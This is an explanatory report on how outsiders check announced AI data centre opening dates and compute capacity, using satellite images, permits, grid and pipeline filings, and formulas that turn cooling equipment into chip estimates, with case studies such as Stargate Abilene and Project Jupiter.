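# Independent verification of AI data centre construction and frontier training progress against stated timelines

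## What is being checked, and who can check it

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. The firms that build and rent these sites announce when each one will open. AI developers make similar announcements about training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Investors, governments and forecasters plan around those dates. Independent verification means checking these claims against evidence that the claimant did not produce. Outsiders can check construction more easily than training, because anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a data centre's roof, but only the developer holds the records of a training run.

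### One gigawatt by July

One example is the claim that a site in Abilene, Texas, will have 1 gigawatt (GW) of power by July 2026. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips there. The builder, Crusoe (2025), announced in March 2025 that it expected to complete the site's second phase in mid-2026, for a total of eight buildings and 1.2 GW. Two months later, Crusoe (2025) instead said it expected to have the new buildings "energized" by then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, made its own forecast in November. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave July 2026 as the month when Abilene would probably cross 1 GW.

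Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated log of the site, has an entry for 28 July 2026. Whether the claim was true by then depends on what the gigawatt figure measures.

| What "1 GW" could mean | Abilene on 28 July 2026 | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings meant for more than 1 GW are standing | All eight have roofs; fit-out continues in four | Yes |
| The substation can carry 1 GW | Looks complete from above | Probably |
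| The whole facility can draw 1 GW | Roughly 580 megawatts (MW), in four buildings | No |
| The computing equipment can draw 1 GW | 412 MW, rising to 824 MW with all eight buildings | No, and the design never reaches it |

The 412 MW figure is an estimate. Epoch AI estimated that buildings 3 and 4 started running about 23 May, because they had looked finished in March and Oracle's public statements implied that they were not yet running in April. But *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the commercial tracker Cleanview, cited Crusoe in reporting that both buildings were still offline in June.

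The builder, Crusoe, had meanwhile changed its own completion date, and in March 2026 it expected to finish the eight buildings by the end of the year (Crusoe, 2026). It also counted an adjacent 900 MW campus for Microsoft towards a new Abilene total of 2.1 GW, so anyone checking that total first needs to define "site".

### The units

A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about what a million American homes use. *IT power* is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone: servers, network and storage. Each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power. *Facility power* covers the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI's database lists 288 MW of facility power and 206 MW of IT power for the first two buildings together. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness), here 1.4. Operators usually publish a PUE based on average energy use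 over a period, which tends to be a little lower, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains.

Companies do not consistently say which kind of power they mean. For a Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the developer Vantage quotes 902 MW and the utility's records list 1.3 GW, according to TechRadar's *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*. Both are correct figures for capacity, but the larger one includes cooling. Epoch AI puts the average draw of the data centres it covers at 60–80% of capacity, so a meter reading below the announced figure does not refute the announcement.

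A site's power supply limits how much equipment it can run, but chips differ in how much they compute per watt, so trackers convert capacity into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. All eight Abilene buildings together would equal about 1.02 million H100s, although Epoch AI thinks they contain newer Nvidia chips.

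A *training run* is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its size is the total number of *FLOP* it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run that occupied all of Abilene, a site of some 4 million square feet, for 100 days at a third of peak speed would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In November 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Abilene will hold. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in the run, and it is the proof that the run reached that point. A checkpoint of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

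### The chain of milestones

Evidence can confirm or refute each step between the press release and the finished model, and different people hold the evidence for different steps.

| Milestone | Who holds the evidence | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company | Yes, the company publishes it |
| Permitted and financed | Local and state agencies; lenders and their lawyers | Permits often, loan terms rarely |
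| Land cleared | Satellite operators | Yes, free |
| Shell built | Satellite operators | Yes, free or at modest cost |
| Cooling and power installed | Satellite operators; equipment suppliers | Mostly, from paid high-resolution images |
| Energised | The utility and the site operator | In part, from filings and heat images |
| Chips installed | The chip owner, the seller and the tenant | Seldom, except from company statements |
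| In use for training | The AI developer and its cloud provider | Only on their word |
| Run started | The developer | Only on its word |
| Run finished | The developer | Only on its word |
| Model released | Everyone | Yes, but the release does not date the run |

The evidence for the upper rows is fairly good at Abilene. Crusoe applied for an air permit for on-site generation in January 2025, according to Cleanview's timeline. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the deal, announced the financial close of the second phase. Satellite images show that land clearing began at the end of May 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the visible stages, from site clearing through foundations, steel, roofing and cladding to the cooling plant and substations. Optical images cannot show the chips inside the buildings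 or what those chips are doing.

Problems arise between finishing a building and powering it. At Port Washington, images from September 2026 show two enclosed buildings. That month, the state regulator closed its case on the transmission line that would feed them without a ruling, and the utility had to file again. TechRadar reports that a longer review could push full power to April 2029. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant at Abilene to supplement limited utility power while it waits for more grid capacity.

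A building with power may also be far from full. Crusoe says it built and energised the first two Abilene buildings in under a year, and Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* gives a similar schedule for AI workloads going live. Epoch AI dates full operation of the first building to about 26 September 2025 and of the second to about 24 December, roughly 16 and 19 months after land clearing. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports that Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, after which the site could start early training and inference (running a finished model for users). These accounts can all be true, because a few racks running in June are enough to support the companies' accounts, while Epoch AI's dates are for a building with some 50,000 chips.

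Another thing to check is who uses the chips, and for what. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Epoch AI's database names a user for only 65% of its chip records, and marks some of those names as speculative. Images of a data centre's roof cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

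### Verification, forecasting and testing

A data centre in the United Arab Emirates provides a good example of verification. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna reported that the "steel structures" of its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the claim with satellite images. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The images refute the ordinary reading of the claim, but the Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. A more precise claim would have left less room for argument.

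Forecasting is a different activity, even when the same people do it with the same photographs. Epoch AI's July date for Abilene was a forecast when it appeared, and no image could have confirmed it then. The two are easy to confuse because trackers print them side by side. Three successive entries in the Abilene log show the problem:

- 28 July 2026: roofs on, substation apparently complete. This rests on a satellite image.
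- 10 September: 618 MW of IT power. This rests on an Oracle earnings call, at which, as Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes it, the company said it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI assumes "delivered" means installed and ready to use.
- 1 November: 824 MW. This rests on analogy. Building 8 in March looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September, and building 3 then took about seven months.

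The log lists the site's current IT power as 824 MW, but its latest image dates from 27 July. Only the July observations count as verification here, because the September figure is a company's statement and the November figure remains a forecast until someone observes the site.

Company statements can nonetheless be better evidence than outside inference. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, put Abilene at 0.6 GW of operating facility power, with four buildings running. Five days later, a post by Oracle, the chip owner, implied that only 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate was then corrected back to two buildings, with the last pair delayed from July to November. Oracle had little obvious reason to understate its progress, so the lower figure is believable, but a correction based on Oracle's own statement is not an independent check.

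Evaluating a finished model is another, separate kind of check. It measures the model's abilities, and even a high score doesn't show whether the training run finished on schedule or took place in the announced building.

### Who checks, and what they gain

Research institutes such as Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists publish their findings for free. In return they gain influence and a reputation for accuracy, which gives them a reason to correct mistakes publicly. The two are not fully independent, because one researcher helped annotate satellite images for Epoch AI before writing the Federation's study. Agreement between them should therefore count for less than agreement between unconnected organisations.

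Commercial trackers sell their findings. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reported, from thermal drone images, that Abilene's first two buildings were operational. Subscribers got the report first, and SynMax later released a public version as a demonstration for prospective clients. Heat is better evidence of running equipment than a finished roof, but "ground-truth verification" is SynMax's own description of a product it sells. SemiAnalysis, another tracker, sells its data centre model to companies, so outsiders cannot readily compare its past estimates with what happened. Journalists want a story and often rely on the trackers for it. TechRadar's account of Port Washington, for example, quotes the head of data centre research at Aterio, another tracker.

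Lenders and contract partners have the most money at stake and some of the best access, but they usually have strong reasons to keep quiet. What they know tends to become public when something goes wrong. On 24 September 2026, Oracle sent a force majeure notice, which protects a party if events outside its control prevent performance, to the developer of Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico. Asianet Newsable's *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD* reported the notice and Oracle's clarification that such notices do not by themselves establish a delay. Outsiders can learn from the notice that Oracle saw a risk, but not much about the project's timing.

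Regulators can demand documents that nobody else can obtain, and much of what they collect becomes public. The Wisconsin case file grew by 564 documents between January and July 2026. However, a utility commission decides whether a power line may be built, and is not particularly concerned with whether Oracle meets its delivery date. Residents and campaigners use the same records for their own purposes. In Memphis, an aerial survey found 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had permits for 15.

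None of these people can see a training run start or stop, but an embedded assessor might be able to. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems or records. The company being checked grants that access on terms that both agree to.

### Why the dates matter to forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress take growth in computing capacity as an input. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading machines had kept pace with the largest training runs, which were growing four- to fivefold a year. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* show the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months, and the record for IT power doubling every ten months. If capacity doubles every seven months, a four-month delay across all the leading sites would leave capacity about a third below the forecast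 on any given day.

One late site need not have that effect. While Abilene slipped, Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. That was two months later than Epoch AI had forecast. A shared cause, such as a shortage of gas turbines or grid connections, is a larger worry because it would delay many sites at once. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data centre capacity may materialise in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. If that is right, a forecaster who relies on the announced figures will overestimate near-term new capacity by about a factor of two.

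## Watching construction through images, permits and filings

Checking an opening date against photographs first requires knowing where the building is. No complete public list of data centres exists, and early reports of a new site may name only a county or a city. Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases, then narrows them down by eye.

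### Finding the building

Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. It scanned the county on Google Earth until it found a large patch of freshly cleared land with big buildings that matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. Searches like this sometimes also reveal other data centres nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When pictures don't reveal a site, a permit with a street address often helps locate it.

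Searching images for data centres without a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts it is feasible, because many large data centres look like any other large, box-shaped building from above.

After finding a large building, an analyst has to rule out a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are usually rectangular, with fans on top, and stand on the roof or around the walls. The generators, which usually burn diesel, look like a row of smaller containers without fans. A substation in the United States looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edge is probably a warehouse.

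These signs can be missing or misleading. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates may be indoors, and a substation next to a data centre may serve a different customer. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility reduced this uncertainty by publishing a Google Earth image with two of the substations marked.

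### Dating a construction stage

Data centres open in phases over many months, so an analyst needs a series of images. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, and anyone can download the images free. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres. Khazna's Ajman data centre covers 100,000 square metres, or about 1,000 pixels, which is enough to show a roof replacing bare earth. But a cooling fan 5.5 metres across, like the ones at Google's site in Omaha, is smaller than a pixel and can't be made out.

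Commercial satellites offer images at resolutions of 30 to 50 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, 400 pixels cover the area of one Sentinel-2 pixel, which the Federation considers enough to identify the main equipment. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres or better so that it can count the fans on each cooling unit, which it uses to estimate a site's power. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, and clouds can obscure even expensive ones. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but users are limited to the dates it offers.

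Satellite images can usually show only that a construction step, such as finishing a roof, happened between one image and the next. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Cleanview found no vertical construction as of April 2026. The June image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* shows structural work on the main buildings. The first structure therefore went up between April and late June, and a more exact date would be a guess. The length of the interval depends on how often satellites capture clear images, so a cloudy month would widen it.

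The same reasoning applies when checking a company's claim against images. If a company says it finished a roof by 1 May, a picture from 10 May without the roof refutes the claim, and a picture from 28 April with the roof confirms it. If the last picture without the roof dates from 20 April and the first with it from 15 May, the images are consistent with the claim but can't confirm it.

An analyst who looks only for walls and a roof can also mistake a late site for one that is on time. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a New Jersey data centre that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne promised 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, and in September an executive said that delivery was imminent. But images from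 that month show rooftop chillers for only 25 MW, and on 15 December workers were still installing the second batch. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the full 50 MW arrived in January or February 2026.

SemiAnalysis drew a similar conclusion about Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas. An image from 29 October 2025 showed several buildings with no chillers, which made Core Scientific's target of delivering 250 MW to its customer CoreWeave by the end of the year look unachievable. Both cases come from SemiAnalysis, which sells tracking data and so had a strong incentive to pick its successes.

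### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation tracked construction in Ajman using mostly free images. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre there, and the images showed that this was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

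The images give less support to the April 2025 claim about finished "steel structures". The image of unfinished foundations was taken 18 days before the claim, so a very fast builder could have put up a frame in between, but later images rule that out. Images from 28 May and 10 June show what are probably concrete slabs being laid over the dark foundation layer, and on 22 August the eastern end of the main building still had bare foundations. The caveat about what Khazna meant by "steel structures" still stands, because photographs can't settle it.

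Khazna's opening date also moved. In October 2024 the company said that the site would be "operational by Q3 2025". By April 2025 it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026. If those are the same milestone, the date slipped by 15 months. The Federation gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Khazna's first date allowed less than a year from breaking ground, so an outsider could have doubted it when it was announced, without looking at any images. The second date allows about 26 months.

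Aerial photographs of xAI's Memphis site made it possible to check its permits, rather than its construction dates. By April 2025, a commissioned flight had photographed 35 gas turbines there, while the site had permits for only 15 temporary ones. The Federation thinks a purchased satellite image would have been enough. Gas turbines are fairly easy to count from above because they stand in rows and have round exhaust stacks and square air filters.

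The Federation calls the extra turbines a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle them, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12, which suggests xAI was keeping to the limit. The count doesn't show how many were running, so it is better evidence of what xAI installed than of what it emitted.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited help in tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from above. The Federation, which reports their argument, concedes the point about chips but defends the images as a check on visible construction. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a photograph is good evidence of whether Khazna had put up a steel frame but not of what it would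 later install under the roof. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can help a little with what will be inside, because the floor plan sometimes shows where the rows of racks will go.

### What the paperwork adds

Photographs show what a company has built. Analysts read permits and regulatory filings to find out what it plans to build next and what might stop it.

Epoch AI gets a lot of information from air quality permits. Data centres normally need one because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the documents give the number of generators and each one's capacity. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Developers often size the generators to carry the whole site at full load, so the generators' total capacity is a clue to the site's peak power. This is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data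 centres have far less backup than they would need to run at full load.

Water and building permits tie a structure to an address and an applicant, and sometimes include a schedule. The stormwater permit for Project Jupiter, for instance, gives 31 December 2027 as the construction completion date. Tax agreements can also help, as one did with Crusoe's Goodnight data centre.

Grid records show how much power a site will get and when. In May 2025 the Memphis utility disclosed that xAI was receiving 150 MW, had asked for another 150 MW and would probably get it that autumn. A request to connect to the grid is much weaker evidence. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of that as phantom demand. Speculative requests slowed once Texas began requiring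 proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

Sites that burn gas to generate their own electricity may need a new pipeline. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) publishes the pipeline company's application, the objections to it and the date when the company expects gas to flow. A developer that promises to open a site before that date needs another source of power until the gas arrives.

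All of these documents record plans, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Local governments differ in what they put online, and some sites may have no permits to read. Where permits are available, they can explain why work on a half-finished site has stopped, and images can show that a company has installed the equipment they list.

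### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter shows why analysts need both kinds of evidence. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for Oracle to lease and OpenAI to use. Oracle said on its June 2026 earnings call that "customer delivery begins in 1H27" (the first half of 2027).

Photographs show steady progress at the site. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 2025. Foundations for two main buildings were under way in February 2026, and by June structural work had begun but no building had a finished roof. Epoch AI projected completion for the end of 2028. It added a year to the stormwater permit's date because of how the site looked in June, so the projection is partly a judgement.

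The filings provide different information because they cover the power supply. The developers wanted to generate electricity on site from gas, which required an air permit and a pipeline.

The developers applied in November 2025 to build two gas plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues found in the state's records that each application asked for an annual limit on nitrogen oxides just under 250 tons, the level at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. The state calculated that one plant could emit as much as 521 tons and the other 388. In March, after some 7,155 comments, it ordered a public hearing and moved its target for finishing the reviews from April to July. On 27 April Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines. The fuel cells are cleaner but still run on gas and need an air permit, so the developers had to apply again.

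The pipeline contract set 15 August 2026 as the date for gas to flow. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, applied to FERC in January for fast-track approval of a 17-mile line, but in March the state refused to let the line cross its land. On 13 April FERC staff protested because the application lacked confirmation that the line would not affect historic properties. The state office that gives this confirmation received the request one day after the protest, according to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026).

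KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026) reports that the federal land agency approved 16 miles of the route after cutting its environmental review from a year to 14 days. But the fast track at FERC closed when the deadline for the missing document passed on 13 May, and a full review began. Bowling's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026) reports that the state land commissioner refused the route a second time in July. In August Energy Transfer told FERC that it now expected gas to flow in February 2027, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

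By then Knuhtsen and colleagues had moved their estimate of first power to 2029. They argued that Transwestern's sworn filings left it with no workable route around the state's land and no way to avoid the full review. That is a strong case that the August 2026 date could not be met. The case for 2029 is weaker, because it depends on how long the review, any appeals and construction will take, which can't be determined from the filings. FERC has since produced an environmental assessment, which suggests that its review is progressing. The state's attorney general has challenged the assessment as inadequate because it leaves out the data centre's own emissions, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). If he forces a longer study, 2029 becomes more plausible.

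Oracle said in July, August and September that the project was on schedule. Those statements don't name a date, and the dates in circulation differ:

| Stated in | Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Pipeline contract | Gas flows | August 2026 |
| June 2026 | Oracle | Customer delivery begins | First half of 2027 |
| June 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues | First power | 2029 |
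| July 2026 | Epoch AI | Construction complete | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Energy Transfer | Gas flows | February 2027 |

Prensa Libre's *Oracle alega fuerza mayor ante retrasos de su centro de datos* cites unnamed people close to the matter, who said the site was due to enter operation in 2028 and that Oracle's force majeure notice was an attempt to postpone payments if it missed that date. Oracle's guidance and the 2028 date can both be right if the guidance refers to the first batch of equipment and the 2028 date to the whole campus. It is hard to test whether the project is "on schedule" until Oracle says which of the two it means.

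In October Oracle began looking for ways around the missing pipeline. It considered trucking in gas, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). It also revised the fuel cell design to cut emissions by about 35%, which gave the state more to review. In early November the state and the developers asked to cancel the 7 December public hearing on the air permit, and the state could not estimate how long its review would take. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (KRWG, 2026) reported the request and described the finished buildings on the campus as still without power. The developer also reportedly gave up its right to a decision by 23 November (Ashraf, *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*). Construction of the power plant can't go ahead without the air permit, though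 work on the buildings could continue.

The revised design also affects estimates of the site's size. Bloom now plans to use only 1,600 MW of the roughly 2,460 MW of fuel cells on the site. Epoch AI's July projection of 1,750 MW of IT power equals the full 2.45 GW divided by a peak PUE of 1.4. Dividing 1,600 MW by 1.4 gives about 1,140 MW. Oracle and its partner reportedly say the planned IT capacity has not changed. If so, they may have intended much of the plant as spare capacity from the start, and the July projection was too high.

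As of April, Cleanview had found no public plans to connect the campus to the local grid, but Oracle now wants a link to El Paso Electric for the last stage of construction, initial commissioning and emergency backup. The county was due to vote on it on 8 December, according to KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026). New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centre projects on her first day in office. The pause may not affect a site already under construction, but KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that a bill in preparation could impose requirements on existing sites too.

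In early December 2026 Oracle's guidance could still come true, since the half-year it refers to hadn't started. The grid link might let Oracle hand over a small first batch of equipment by June 2027, which would be enough to meet the wording "customer delivery begins". Running most of the campus by then looks very unlikely, because the developers would need a permit that has no decision date, a pipeline that will arrive in February at the earliest, and then time to build and test one of the world's largest fuel cell plants.

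### How much the trackers miss

Work this detailed is possible only for known sites. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI can't measure data centres it hasn't found, so it starts from chip sales. Relatively few companies make AI chips, so total sales are easier to estimate than the number of data centres. Epoch AI keeps a separate database of these sales, converts them into computing capacity, and compares the total with the capacity at the sites it has found.

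Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. Epoch AI generally assumes that chips take one quarter to get from the seller into a working data centre. If they take longer, fewer of the chips sold are running, and the database covers more of the total than it seems to. The capacity of the known sites is also an estimate, because Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a building holds. At 46% coverage, the world has about 2.2 times as much AI computing capacity as the database shows, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 times across the interval.

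Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and lists planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. It also covers the United States better than other countries. The rest of the gap is sites too obscure to appear in the news or other databases, and data centres under 100 MW, which are individually minor but could add up to a lot of computing.

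Estimates of how much capacity is under construction can vary with coverage. Sightline Climate, a research firm, counted about 5 GW under construction out of the 12 GW it expected to open in the United States in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues, using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that, though outsiders can't easily check their figure.

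These gaps hardly matter for a claim about one well-known site, such as Abilene, but they matter much more for a claim about an AI developer's total computing capacity, because the developer may rent part of it in buildings that no tracker has found.

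## From cooling equipment to computing capacity in use

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove. The cooling equipment on a data centre's roof or along its walls therefore roughly indicates how much power the chips inside could use. Epoch AI uses a few short formulas to estimate the number of chips from this equipment. The estimate is of what the building could do with everything running, and finding out whether anything is running takes different evidence.

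### From fans to chips

The first formula estimates IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

A cooling unit's capacity is the rate at which it can remove heat, in megawatts. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity closely follows the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, all of which an analyst can see from above. It uses one model for air-cooled chillers, which chill water and blow the heat away with fans, and another for cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it. The cooling overhead, which is a little more than 1 but less than the peak PUE, allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

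The second formula adds the rest of the building:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

When it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Average PUE is a rough guide to the peak. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW. The peak should be slightly higher than the average because hot days require more cooling.

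The third formula converts power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead accounts for the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server holding 72 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74, so each watt of chip power comes with another 0.74 watts for the equipment around it.

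The last formula expresses the chips as H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100.

The first building at Stargate Abilene has rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI puts the building's IT power at 103 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the chillers must be able to remove between 103 and 144 MW of heat. The table applies the remaining steps to this building, assuming 1,200 watts per chip.

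| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Chip quantity | 103 MW / (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14) | About 49,000 |
| Peak speed | 50,400 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2.52 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| H100-equivalents | 2.52 × 10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | About 127,000 |

Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips per building, close to the 49,000 in the second row. Epoch AI's totals work out at 50,400 per building, so the last two rows use that number. Because Crusoe also reported the 103 MW, the match shows only that its two figures are consistent with each other and with Nvidia's specifications.

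These last steps can easily introduce a factor-of-two error. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the headline figure and that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs don't use. Chip names can cause the same error. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, but people who say "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 B200s. Taking the phrase literally would double the estimate for the first Abilene building to about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

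Companies often don't disclose which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring at the time, with its usual lag of one quarter. For example, it assumes that a Google data centre that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and v7. Some of Epoch AI's chip ownership records came from studying data centres, so it excludes those to avoid circular reasoning.

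This guess about the chips can matter more than the estimate of power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a log of a site in Nebraska, lists 79 MW of IT power for each of the three finished buildings, but about 40,000 H100-equivalents for the first and about 111,000 for the third, which opened two years later. Assuming the wrong generation of chip for the third building could therefore cut its estimated computing capacity by more than half without changing its estimated power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a list of changes to its database, records a similar case at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI replaced most of the Huawei chips it had assumed there with a mix of other types. This cut the site's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, but its estimated power only from 199 MW to 197 MW.

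### How large the errors are

Omaha also provided one of the best checks on the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

That is a very good match, but the permit only confirms the towers' capacity. Dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of at most 1.2 gives an IT power of at least 175 MW, more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each Omaha building. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them well below their nominal rating. In either case, an estimate based on cooling capacity alone would have greatly overstated the computing inside.

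Based on specifications, a unit's real capacity could be between half and double the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. It has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of that value.

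Epoch AI adjusted the model using this same reference data, and acknowledges that the largest error was higher before the adjustment. The range of 77% to 118% therefore describes how well the model fits data that was used to adjust it. A fairer test would use new sites and record the estimates before anyone learned the true values. For an unfamiliar site, Epoch AI's wider estimate of its own error is more useful. It says that an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 103 MW, that range is about 74 to 144 MW.

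Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled units for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it recognised was unrealistic for a building of that size. Glenn Lockwood's online notes on the site describe closed-loop dry coolers in two "fins" beside the building, which handle over 90% of the cooling.

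Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. Based on photographs, Lockwood thinks it is a data centre Microsoft had planned at 450 MW. The mistaken figure was therefore more than three times too high, far outside the factor of 1.4. Epoch AI caught this error because the result was absurd, but it might have missed one that overstated a building's power by 50%.

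The forecast for the whole Fairwater site has changed a lot too. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, and warned that these estimates were more speculative than its others. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 MW of IT power from 11 buildings in May 2028. The current entry lists satellite images, company statements, filings and chip data as its sources, so the forecast no longer appears to use the cooling model.

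Epoch AI cannot use the cooling model for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count. It has to rely on permits, company statements or knowledge of the chips, so differences between trackers are harder to resolve. Cleanview had Amazon's New Carlisle site passing 1 GW in March 2026, while Epoch AI's list of changes shows it rising from 910 MW to 1,037 MW on 19 October. The two trackers may be measuring different things, since Epoch AI's list uses IT power, and 910 MW of IT power is already about 1.1 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

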